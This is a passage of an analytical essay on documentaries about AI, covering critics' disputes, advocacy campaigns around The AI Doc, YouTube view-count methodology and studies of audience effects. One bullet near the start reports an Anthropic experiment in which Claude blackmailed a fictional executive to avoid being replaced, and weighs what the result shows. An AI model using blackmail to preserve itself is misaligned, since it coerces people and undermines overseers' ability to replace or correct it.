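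Weiss-Blatt has nearly the opposite complaint, that Roher makes the pessimists look moderate by leaving out their proposals. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Leahy has called for a 20-year pause in development. She is right that viewers should know this. But Yudkowsky meant airstrikes as a way to enforce an international agreement, so quoting the line without that context would also have been misleading.

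She also disputes three factual claims.

- **Blackmail.** In an experiment by Anthropic, its model Claude blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to have it replaced. Roher asks whether anyone taught it to do that, and Ladish says that it learned on its own. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers had worked through hundreds of prompts to produce this result. Both points can be true. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but the researchers had put evidence of the executive's affair in its emails and left it few other ways to avoid replacement. The experiment shows that a model can choose blackmail, not that it often would in ordinary use, and Ladish's answer blurs the two.

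- **Sandwiches.** Leahy says that there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on developing AI. Weiss-Blatt points out that laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and much else already apply to AI, so his claim is false as a statement about law in general. He would have been on firmer ground comparing inspections. American health inspectors can close a sandwich shop, but when the film came out no federal regulator had to approve a new AI model before its release.

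- **Water.** The journalist Karen Hao says that people may run out of drinking water because of data centres. Weiss-Blatt says that a key figure on water in Hao's book was too high by a factor of 4,500, and that data centres use about 0.1% of the water in Maricopa County, a dry part of Arizona. The figures make a general shortage caused by data centres look very unlikely. They don't rule out trouble in a particular town, which may be all Hao meant.

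### Emily Bender's objections

Emily Bender, a computational linguist interviewed in the film, is one of its harshest critics. Four days after the premiere, she and Decca Muldowney published their objections in a newsletter.

Bender had agreed to take part because she thought Roher was trying to make sense of the talk about AI so he could inform his audience. "This is not what happened," the two write. They do not accuse him of lying to her, and he may not have. A dozen people shaped the film, and it may well have changed after her interview, especially if she was interviewed before Roher suggested putting his baby at the centre.

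They object mainly to the film's structure. Roher starts with people who predict extinction and continues with people who predict paradise, so these become the two ends of the debate and he tries to find a way between them. Bender rejects both ends. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in a KQED interview about their book *The AI Con* that those who fear AI and those who promote it are two sides of one coin. Both groups expect the technology to become enormously powerful, so an audience that hears only from them will take that for granted.

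In *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026), TheWrap's critic also thought the film's order was a problem. Roher opens with desperation, turns to hope and ends, in the critic's summary, by deciding that both sides have problems and everyone must do their best. He could have begun with people AI has already harmed and then asked Altman about them. The same interviews would then have made a film about responsibility, and extinction might have come up as one danger among several.

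Muldowney and Bender also say that Roher lets nonsense go unchallenged. One speaker says that AI can make pictures and video "from scratch", although these systems depend on huge collections of pictures and video that people made. Another notes that language models learn patterns in text, such as full stops at the ends of sentences, and concludes that AI can uncover the patterns of the whole universe. Roher should have questioned the second claim. The first is partly defensible, since a generated picture is usually not a copy of any single existing one, but it leaves out the artists whose work made the picture possible.

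The two writers are less convincing when they describe the technology both camps expect as "imaginary". Nobody has built a superintelligence, but expecting much more capable AI is no longer fanciful. MIRI notes that four years earlier, models could handle programming tasks that take ten seconds, and that models now complete tasks that take hours or even days. Bender can reasonably say that this progress may not lead to extinction or paradise, but to dismiss it as hype, she would have to explain why the models can now do so much more.

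She has more support on the harms AI already causes. TechRepublic quotes her view that the usual way of talking about AI can "exclude and dehumanize the people it is already impacting". Pulliam-Moore (2026), reviewing the film for The Verge in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, thought it was at its best in the third round. But Roher hurries through that round, and the badly paid workers who prepare data for AI companies get little attention. Tallerico, who liked the film, also wanted more on fake nude images and on chatbots that have helped people kill themselves.

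Mowshowitz would, if anything, give these subjects less time. He accepts that deepfakes and lost jobs are real problems but considers some of the other complaints close to fake. He and Bender disagree mostly about how likely extinction is. Even a chance of a few per cent would give a director good reason to put extinction first, but if the chance is practically zero, every minute spent on it takes time from people who need help now. Roher never tries to settle this, and perhaps no film-maker could, but he could have asked Yudkowsky to answer Bender's objections and shown the reply.

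The makers have defended the family story and the emotional style, mainly as ways to hold an audience. That explains why Roher is on screen so much, but not why he left doubtful claims unanswered, since an animated caption could have corrected them and still suited the film's style. Roher, Tyrell and Kwan also joined Veatch in Sundance Institute's *Beyond the Hype*, a recorded discussion of the two Sundance documentaries about AI.

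### Other reviews

Most critics were kinder to the film than Bender. Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of 57 reviews as favourable, while Metacritic, which scores reviews instead of sorting them into good and bad, gave it 65 out of 100. Many critics seem to have liked the film but had reservations.

Tallerico praised Roher for starting a conversation and not forcing a conclusion. His main objection was that Roher hardly asks who will be able to afford the tutor for every child and the doctor in every home that the optimists promise. The Nonfics reviewer thought other documentaries about social problems should copy the last part, in which Roher stops swinging between fear and hope and asks what people can do, but found little in the film that would surprise anyone who already followed the subject.

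TheWrap's reviewer objected that Roher gives equal weight to company heads who stand to make a fortune from AI, and never really confronts them about it. Pulliam-Moore thought the first half played like a long advertisement, because predictions of doom also make AI companies seem important. Such predictions can work as advertising when the head of an AI company makes them, as Musk does in Paine's film. But it is hard to see how Yudkowsky's could, since he wants governments to forbid these companies' main project.

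Both reviewers noticed that the two film-makers say almost nothing about what AI is doing to film-making. The omission is strange because they knew about that threat at first hand and would not have needed an expert to explain it. Roher fills the film with his own drawings, and the team hired a stop-motion studio in Toronto.

The interviews were also out of date by the time the film reached cinemas. Altman was being criticized for a deal with the US Department of Defense, and Amodei was fighting the same department over limits on its use of Anthropic's models. Roher could not have predicted either dispute. Tyrell told Inverse that a version made a year earlier or later would have looked very different, but thought that parts of the film fit the news well.

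### Ghost in the Machine

Bender much prefers *Ghost in the Machine*, in which she also appears. Its director, Valerie Veatch, joined a group of artists OpenAI had invited to test its video generator, Sora, and was horrified by the racist and sexist videos it produced. In Sundance Institute's *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, she recalled that when she raised this with the company, the response was "Don't ask these questions."

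Roher and Veatch were both frightened by a program that makes pictures. Roher asked experts about his child's future, while Veatch began reading and following footnotes, and came to believe that today's AI has its roots in attempts to rank people.

Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed some of the basic tools of statistics in the late nineteenth century. Both were leading supporters of eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and they used these tools to study heredity and compare people by supposed quality. Machine learning relies heavily on statistics. Veatch traces this history through the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, and on to Silicon Valley.

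anlen and Cizek call the film a treatise, which is a good word for it, since Veatch has a case to make. The case is strong where people still use machines to sort other people. An employer whose software scores applicants, or a police force whose software predicts crime, should know how earlier attempts to measure human worth went wrong. It is weaker as an argument about AI in general. Doctors use Pearson's methods to test vaccines, and his opinions don't make the vaccines any less effective.

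Book and Film Globe's *At Sundance, Filmmaking and the Festival Contemplate Apocalypse and Rebirth Collide* adds the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing neo-Nazi messages within 16 hours in 2016. Tay had learned from users' messages, many of them deliberately vile, which is better evidence of careless design than of a line of descent from Galton.

Veatch leaves out the possibility that the companies could build artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Sundance Institute's article, every promise of AGI in her film is "just another sales pitch to investors". Companies do use AGI to raise money, but a company can pitch something it is able to build. Viewers who accept this part of the film would be badly prepared for AI that can do most people's jobs, and would have little reason to ask who should control it.

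One review called Veatch's film behind the times. Muldowney and Bender reply that history does not go out of date when the industry changes its marketing. They are right, but a claim about what AI cannot do can go out of date within months. Rotten Tomatoes counted 75% of 20 reviews of the film as favourable, a little below the figure for *The AI Doc*.

### AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About

Nick Holt chose almost the opposite cast, founders of the field who have changed their minds, beginning with Geoffrey Hinton. Weitzman ended up more afraid of the people who built AI than of the machines.

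A change of mind like Hinton's is some evidence, because he understands the technology and must have found it unpleasant to turn against his life's work. Some of Roher's pessimists have made the same argument for two decades, so a sceptic can more easily dismiss them as committed to it.

But a film that picks people because they changed their minds can explain why they did, though it gives no idea of how many didn't. Plenty of equally distinguished researchers heard the same arguments and were not persuaded. The best-known example is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks.

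A cast of founders is also narrow for a film about how AI affects everyone else. It leaves out the workers who label AI's data and the people harmed by its mistakes, who are the subject of Veatch's film. Veatch's film, however, has no one like Hinton to explain why someone who knows neural networks well might fear them. Roher interviewed people from all of these camps and could have had them answer one another, but his film does little of this.

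### The campaign around the film

Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando, three co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, appear in *The AI Doc*. The group's page about the film offers a discussion guide, a report on what governments and companies should do, a donation link and an invitation to "Join the Human Movement". In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), the group asked readers to share the film with five people and hold screenings, hoping to create "massive public pressure" on law and culture.

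The campaign's demands are fairly moderate. Its seven principles include testing products before release, making companies liable for harm, not designing AI to imitate people, and international limits. MIRI also used the film to win people over, but its guide ends with a call for a ban on building superintelligence. Both groups can use the film because Roher ends it with a general appeal to act.

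The campaign's list of allies includes two groups led by other interviewees, Ladish's Palisade Research and Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. Weiss-Blatt notes that the Future of Life Institute gave Harris's group $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. She concludes that Harris is not neutral, though Roher lets him take a position between the pessimists and the optimists.

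Harris is among the first people to frighten Roher, telling him about friends in the field who do not expect their children to reach high school. Later he describes a narrow path between unrestricted AI and a complete halt, which more or less becomes the film's conclusion. Viewers may accept it as the sensible middle without noticing that one of the pessimists proposed it.

Weiss-Blatt is less fair to Harris elsewhere. In one scene, Roher hopes that AI might help with his father's cancer, and Harris looks moved. She contrasts this with a 2023 interview in which Harris said he would not have accepted a cure for his own mother's cancer if it meant human extinction a year later. Almost anybody would say the same, so his answer doesn't show that he opposes using AI in medicine.

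Advocacy of this kind is promotion, since the group uses a film to seek members, donations and influence. Google's promotion of *The Thinking Game* differs because Google sells AI, and a film that makes its laboratory look wise helps the business whether or not that impression is accurate. Harris's group has no product for the film to sell. It can still be wrong, and it would harm the public if it persuaded governments to delay useful medicines for no good reason.

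Google also owned the film it promoted, while Focus Features owns *The AI Doc*. Nothing on record suggests that Harris's group had editorial control, but it could still have influenced the film by giving the producers the idea and much of their first understanding of the subject.

The group is open about its aims. On its pages, it names the co-founders who appear in the film and explains what it wants viewers to do, whereas Google's announcement of the free release did not mention that Google had reportedly paid for the production. But people who only watch *The AI Doc* don't see those pages unless they scan the code at the end. The film presents Harris as one of about 40 experts a worried father has gone to for advice. Roher could have told viewers in one line of narration that Harris had approached the producers first.

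## Viewing figures and studies of audiences

On 17 February 2026 *The Thinking Game* had 301,913,693 views on YouTube, according to FindTube.ai (2026), a video search company that copied the figures into a blog post. *AlphaGo* had about 34 million after more than five years on the same channel. YouTube counts views much shorter than a full film, and its totals include people who saw a video as an advertisement, so these figures do not show how many people watched either film in full.

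### DeepMind's two films on YouTube

*The Thinking Game* gained views very quickly at first, then much more slowly. In late December, Hassabis announced that it had passed 200 million views within four weeks of its free release, and Benzinga's *Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO* (2025) put the count at about 217 million on 30 December. By 19 January it was nearing 300 million, according to The Express Tribune. If "nearing" meant at least 285 million, the film gained at least 3.4 million views a day in the three weeks before that date and at most 0.6 million a day in the month after it.

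*The Thinking Game* probably drew more views in its first two weeks on DeepMind's YouTube channel than all 301 of the channel's videos had by October 2025. *Google DeepMind Youtube channel statistics* lists their total as 76.5 million. In early January 2025, the whole channel had 17,000 to 21,000 views a day, according to vidIQ's *Google DeepMind Статистика канала YouTube* (2025).

*AlphaGo* accounted for nearly half of the older total. Let's Play Index, which ranks the channel's videos, lists it with 33,968,308 views. The ranking is undated, but it includes a demonstration that DeepMind published in August 2025 and omits *The Thinking Game*, so it must have been compiled after that demonstration was published and before the film was added to the channel.

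The same ranking is a better clue than most later retellings to how Kohs's first film may have shaped public memory. DeepMind's recording of game two, in which AlphaGo played Move 37, had 1.5 million views. Its recordings of all five games had 8.4 million, a quarter of the film's total. Most people who followed the match live did so elsewhere, largely in East Asia, but people who look for it on YouTube today are much more likely to watch Kohs's film than the recordings of the games.

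### What YouTube counts as a view

A company can pay YouTube to show its video as an advertisement. Google's *About YouTube ads and view metrics* defines a video's public view count as the sum of its advertising views and its organic views, which are those from outside advertisements.

An 84-minute film could run on YouTube as either of two kinds of ad. A skippable in-stream ad plays before or during another video, and the viewer can skip it. An in-feed ad appears as a thumbnail among search results or recommendations, and the viewer can click it or let it play. Google charges the advertiser for a skippable ad once the viewer watches 30 seconds or clicks, and for an in-feed ad after a click or ten seconds of play.

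The public counter follows a slightly different rule. Google says the counter adds a view from an ad when someone has watched for about as long as an organic view requires. PPC Land's *Explaining YouTube views* (2026) points out that YouTube never published that length. Google's help pages contradict each other on some kinds of ads, but one gives 30 seconds for skippable ads. If that was the rule when *The Thinking Game* came out, someone shown the film as a skippable ad could add a view by watching 0.6% of it.

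A view count can also understate the audience, because three people watching one television together add a single view. YouTube tries to remove plays that don't come from real interest, such as one person running the same video on several devices, according to its *How engagement metrics are counted*. A very large total is therefore less likely to come from automated viewing than from brief viewing by real people.

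Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, even when a video plays automatically on the home page or when someone rests the cursor on its thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). YouTube left the old totals unchanged. Any count for *The Thinking Game* after August therefore mixes two definitions, and the February figure is better for comparison with *AlphaGo*.

### Likes and advertising

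A viewer who presses the like button has at least reacted to the film. The like count for *AlphaGo* comes from a separate Let's Play Index ranking, which may be somewhat older than the index's ranking by views, so the film's true ratio of likes to views may be higher.

| Film | Views | Likes | Likes per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Thinking Game* | 301,913,693 | 189,405 | 0.6 |
| *AlphaGo* | 33,968,308 | 261,959 | 7.7 |

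*AlphaGo* has more likes than *The Thinking Game*, though it has about a ninth of the views. The films have the same director, are on the same channel, and are similar in subject and length, so none of these can explain the difference in likes per view.

Paid promotion could explain why *The Thinking Game* has a lower rate of likes per view than *AlphaGo*, because people who are waiting for a different video rarely like the advertisement. As an illustration, if people who chose *The Thinking Game* liked it at the *AlphaGo* rate and nobody who saw it as an advertisement liked it, its 189,405 likes would imply about 25 million organic views, or 8% of the total. The other 92% would come from advertising.

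That calculation is probably too harsh. More people now watch YouTube on a television, where pressing "like" is awkward. YouTube may also have recommended the film to a huge number of people with only a mild interest in AI, while viewers of *AlphaGo* were more likely to have looked for that film. A low ratio of likes is consistent with paid promotion but does not prove it.

The subscriber numbers follow a similar pattern. Up to October 2025, DeepMind's channel had gained one subscriber for every 115 views. By about May 2026, it had 705.6 million views and 886,000 subscribers, according to RealtimeSubCount. It had added 629 million views and 221,000 subscribers since October, or one subscriber for every 2,850 views. *The Thinking Game* had supplied about half of the new views by February. Unless the film's views began growing quickly again after that, DeepMind's other videos must also have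 gained hundreds of millions of views, which looks more like a campaign for the whole channel than enthusiasm for one film.

The sudden slowdown in January would also fit a campaign, since advertisers usually set a budget and an end date. But the holidays had ended, and YouTube may have started recommending other videos.

These signs are all indirect, and Google does not seem to have said publicly whether it advertised the film. DeepMind could settle the question in a few minutes. YouTube lets a channel's owner filter paid from organic views and likes, according to PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026). The owner can also see how long people watched.

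Cinema distributors routinely pay to show people trailers, and nobody counts those people as part of the film's audience. If Google did pay for most of these views, the 300 million figure does not measure how much the public wanted to see a documentary about protein structures. The number of unpaid views could still have been very large, and even 25 million would be remarkable for this subject.

### Cinema tickets and streaming

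The best-studied documentary of recent decades, *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), had a much smaller audience as measured by ticket sales. The film, in which the former American vice-president Al Gore explains climate change, took about $24 million in American cinemas, or fewer than four million tickets at the average price of the time, roughly $6.50. Most of those viewers had paid, travelled to a cinema and stayed for an hour and a half, so a ticket is much stronger evidence of attention than a YouTube view.

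*The AI Doc* opened in cinemas too, but streaming will probably bring it most of its audience. When it reached Netflix and other services in September 2026, the Center for Humane Technology wrote that hundreds of millions of people could now see it conveniently. That figure is for people with access to the film, who always far outnumber those who watch it.

Netflix has normally published viewing figures every six months, so the first full figure for *The AI Doc* should appear in early 2027. Netflix counts views much more strictly than YouTube does, dividing the total hours watched by the length of the film. Two people who each watch half of it count as one view, and someone who leaves after a minute adds almost nothing.

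This measure is also stricter than Netflix's for *The Social Dilemma* (2020), its documentary about the harms of social media, in which Tristan Harris is again a leading interviewee. Netflix announced that 38 million households had chosen to watch that film in its first four weeks, but it counted any household that watched for at least two minutes.

Outsiders have much less evidence about the audience for *Do You Trust This Computer?* Musk's free streaming weekend ran on the film's own website, so any viewing figure for it would have to come from the film's promoters.

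### A short film about a hunger strike

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi led a hunger strike outside DeepMind's London offices. He wanted the company to say it would stop developing more advanced AI if the other laboratories did the same. He then made a short film about the strike and later reported the results on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects.

The film had 87,000 views, 900 likes and 2,600 hours of watching, an average of 1 minute and 48 seconds per view. Trazzi had planned a 25-minute film. If the finished film was about that long, the hours watched equal some 6,200 complete viewings, and Netflix's method would give that figure for the same audience instead of 87,000. The short average is not suspicious, since people abandon most online videos early, and the ratio of likes to views is higher than for *AlphaGo*.

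We can't calculate the equivalent number of complete viewings for *The Thinking Game*, because DeepMind has not published the hours watched. If its average view were as short as Trazzi's, its 301.9 million views would equal about 6.4 million complete viewings. The true number could be much higher or lower.

Trazzi does not think the size of its audience was the film's main achievement. He writes that about two weeks after he published it, Hassabis said he would pause if everyone else did. Trazzi had received many comments about the film from friends at DeepMind. He assumes that people inside the company were watching it, and that this put pressure on Hassabis or led a journalist to ask him about pausing.

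He acknowledges that this is an assumption, and it is a weak one. The comments are evidence that some employees saw the film, but not that Hassabis did. The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News and Le Monde had all covered the strike, so a journalist could have known about Trazzi's demand without the film. Hassabis had also raised the idea before, saying in a 2022 episode of DeepMind's podcast that as AI systems approached a grey zone of danger, it might be best to pause improving their performance and study them in detail.

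It is more plausible that the strike and the coverage of it made the question topical, and that the film helped a little. Somebody could check this by asking the journalist why the question came up. The low number of complete viewings doesn't count against Trazzi here, because a film aimed at a laboratory's staff could succeed with a few hundred viewers if they were the right ones.

Hassabis's remark may matter less now. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to concentrate on his drug company, according to *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. If so, whoever decides what DeepMind builds is not bound by an answer he gave in an interview.

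### What two viewers wrote

The Huxiu essay is by someone who works at a Chinese AI laboratory. When he heard that Hassabis was leaving, he decided to go carefully through the biography of Hassabis and the documentary about him. He also had other sources and a professional interest, and his account includes OpenAI's success with language models and Google's decision to merge its two laboratories, neither of which Kohs covers in the film.

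The FindTube.ai post, signed by the company's chief operating officer, also shows the film's influence. He admires Hassabis for choosing speed over money and for releasing the protein structures for free. He writes that the film ends with Hassabis comparing AGI to the arrival of an alien civilisation, but the comparison comes about twenty minutes before the end, and the speaker is probably Stuart Russell. He remembered the warning but attributed it to the film's hero, which made it another sign of Hassabis's sense of responsibility.

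We can't judge how common this is from one mistake in one company's blog. A survey could easily measure it by asking viewers, a week after they watched the film, who gave each of its warnings.

### Experiments on viewers

The public argument about the nine films does not seem to draw on any surveys of viewers before and after watching. The same is true of *The Social Dilemma*, although its makers hoped to change how people use their phones, which is fairly easy to measure. Some critics say that *The AI Doc* spreads panic, and some campaigners say that it alerts people to the risks of AI, but neither group has tested its claims about viewers.

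Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came closest to testing whether such films distract people from AI's present harms, but they used news headlines instead of films. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants were randomly assigned to see headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout.

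The experiments bear on Emily Bender's complaint about *The AI Doc*. They give some reason to doubt that viewers who start to fear extinction will stop caring about deepfakes or biased software, though she may still be right that Roher gives extinction too much of the film's limited time. However, reading a few headlines is very different from watching a frightened father for 104 minutes, and an effect measured straight afterwards may be gone in a week.

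### Lessons from climate and fracking films

Researchers have studied some environmental documentaries much more carefully. Jessica Nolan asked in a 2010 article in *Environment and Behavior* whether *An Inconvenient Truth* had achieved its aims. In her first study, she surveyed viewers before and after the film and found that it increased their knowledge of the causes of global warming, their concern, and their willingness to reduce their own emissions. In her second, she checked what people had done a month later and found that their willingness had not necessarily turned into action.

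The first result alone would have made the film look very successful. Nolan's design is limited because people who choose to see a film about climate change are not typical of the public, and people who have just watched one can guess which answers the researcher hopes for.

Rachel Howell found a similar fading in 2011, when she surveyed British viewers of *The Age of Stupid* (2009), a climate film set partly in a ruined future. Viewers left more concerned, more motivated and more confident that they could do something. When she asked again 10 to 14 weeks later, these effects had gone. Her viewers were already unusually concerned about the climate before the screening. *The AI Doc* ends by asking the audience to act, so viewers' answers three months later matter much more than their answers right after the film.

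In *The Al Gore effect* (2011), Grant Jacobsen used purchases of carbon offsets, rather than questionnaires, to study responses to *An Inconvenient Truth*. Carbon offsets are voluntary payments to cancel out one's own emissions. Jacobsen compared American postal areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with areas further away. In the two months after the release, purchases in the nearer areas rose by 50% relative to the others.

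If monthly purchases rose from 10 to 18 near the cinemas and from 10 to 12 in areas without the film, the relative increase would be 50%, because 1.8 divided by 1.2 is 1.5. The areas without the film show roughly how much purchases would have risen anyway, for example because of national news.

However, distributors may well have sent the film to places where people were already becoming more interested in the climate. Jacobsen answers that the two groups of areas had similar buying patterns at other times, which makes his result fairly convincing. But few people buy offsets, so a 50% rise could involve only a small number of households. He also found little evidence that the new buyers bought again a year later.

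The most lasting effect on record comes from *Gasland* (2010), Josh Fox's film about fracking, the extraction of gas by forcing liquid into rock. In *"No Fracking Way!"* (2015), Ion Bogdan Vasi and colleagues used data from 2010 to 2013 and found that the film led to more internet searches, social media posts and newspaper articles about fracking. They also found that local screenings in the states above the Marcellus Shale, a large gas field in the eastern United States, contributed to protests, which contributed to local bans on fracking.

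This study is limited because activists choose where to hold screenings. A town where people are already angry about fracking is more likely both to show the film and to ban fracking, and the researchers could adjust for that anger only as far as they could measure it beforehand. Still, the study suggests that a documentary may have a longer-lasting effect when a local group uses it to organise than when people just watch it alone.

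The Center for Humane Technology seems to be trying something similar with *The AI Doc* when it asks supporters to hold screenings. But a town's residents can't stop a laboratory in San Francisco from training a model the way they can stop a gas well. The nearest equivalent is probably a data centre that needs local permission. A researcher could record where and when people screen the film, then see whether opposition to data centres grows faster there than in similar places without screenings.

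Jacobsen's method would be harder to use for these films because it depends on a film being available in some places and not in others, and YouTube and Netflix release films almost everywhere at once. Researchers would have to create their own comparison group. They could recruit several thousand people, invite a randomly chosen half to watch *The AI Doc*, and question everyone beforehand, the next day and three months later.

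Some people won't accept such an invitation, but a calculation can adjust for this. Suppose 45% of the invited group watch the film, and 5% of the others watch it anyway. If worry about AI ends up 2 percentage points higher in the invited group, the film raised worry among the people who watched because of the invitation by about 2 / (0.45 − 0.05) = 5 percentage points. This calculation is valid only if the invitation itself doesn't change anybody's opinion. A study like this would cost far less than making the film, and Google could run one for *The Thinking Game* even more easily.

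### Why opinion polls can't fill the gap

National polls cannot isolate the effect of *The AI Doc* on public worry about AI, because other things also changed in the months after its release. AI-driven hacks and other incidents alarmed people who follow the subject, as Democracy Now! noted when it interviewed Roher and Harris in October 2026. AI products and the news about jobs changed too. A national poll reflects the combined effect of all of these, and there is no comparison group that lived through the same months without the film's release.

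The effect of Paine's film on its audience is also hard to isolate. In the three weeks before it opened in April 2018, newspapers revealed how Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data, and a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Less than a week after the premiere, Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress. By the end of that month, people had plenty of reasons to distrust computers more that were unrelated to Paine or Musk.

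The timing of the largest recent change in American opinion about AI suggests that films had little to do with it. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by August 2023. None of the nine films first appeared between the last two polls. ChatGPT came out just before the December 2022 poll, and millions of people tried it within months.
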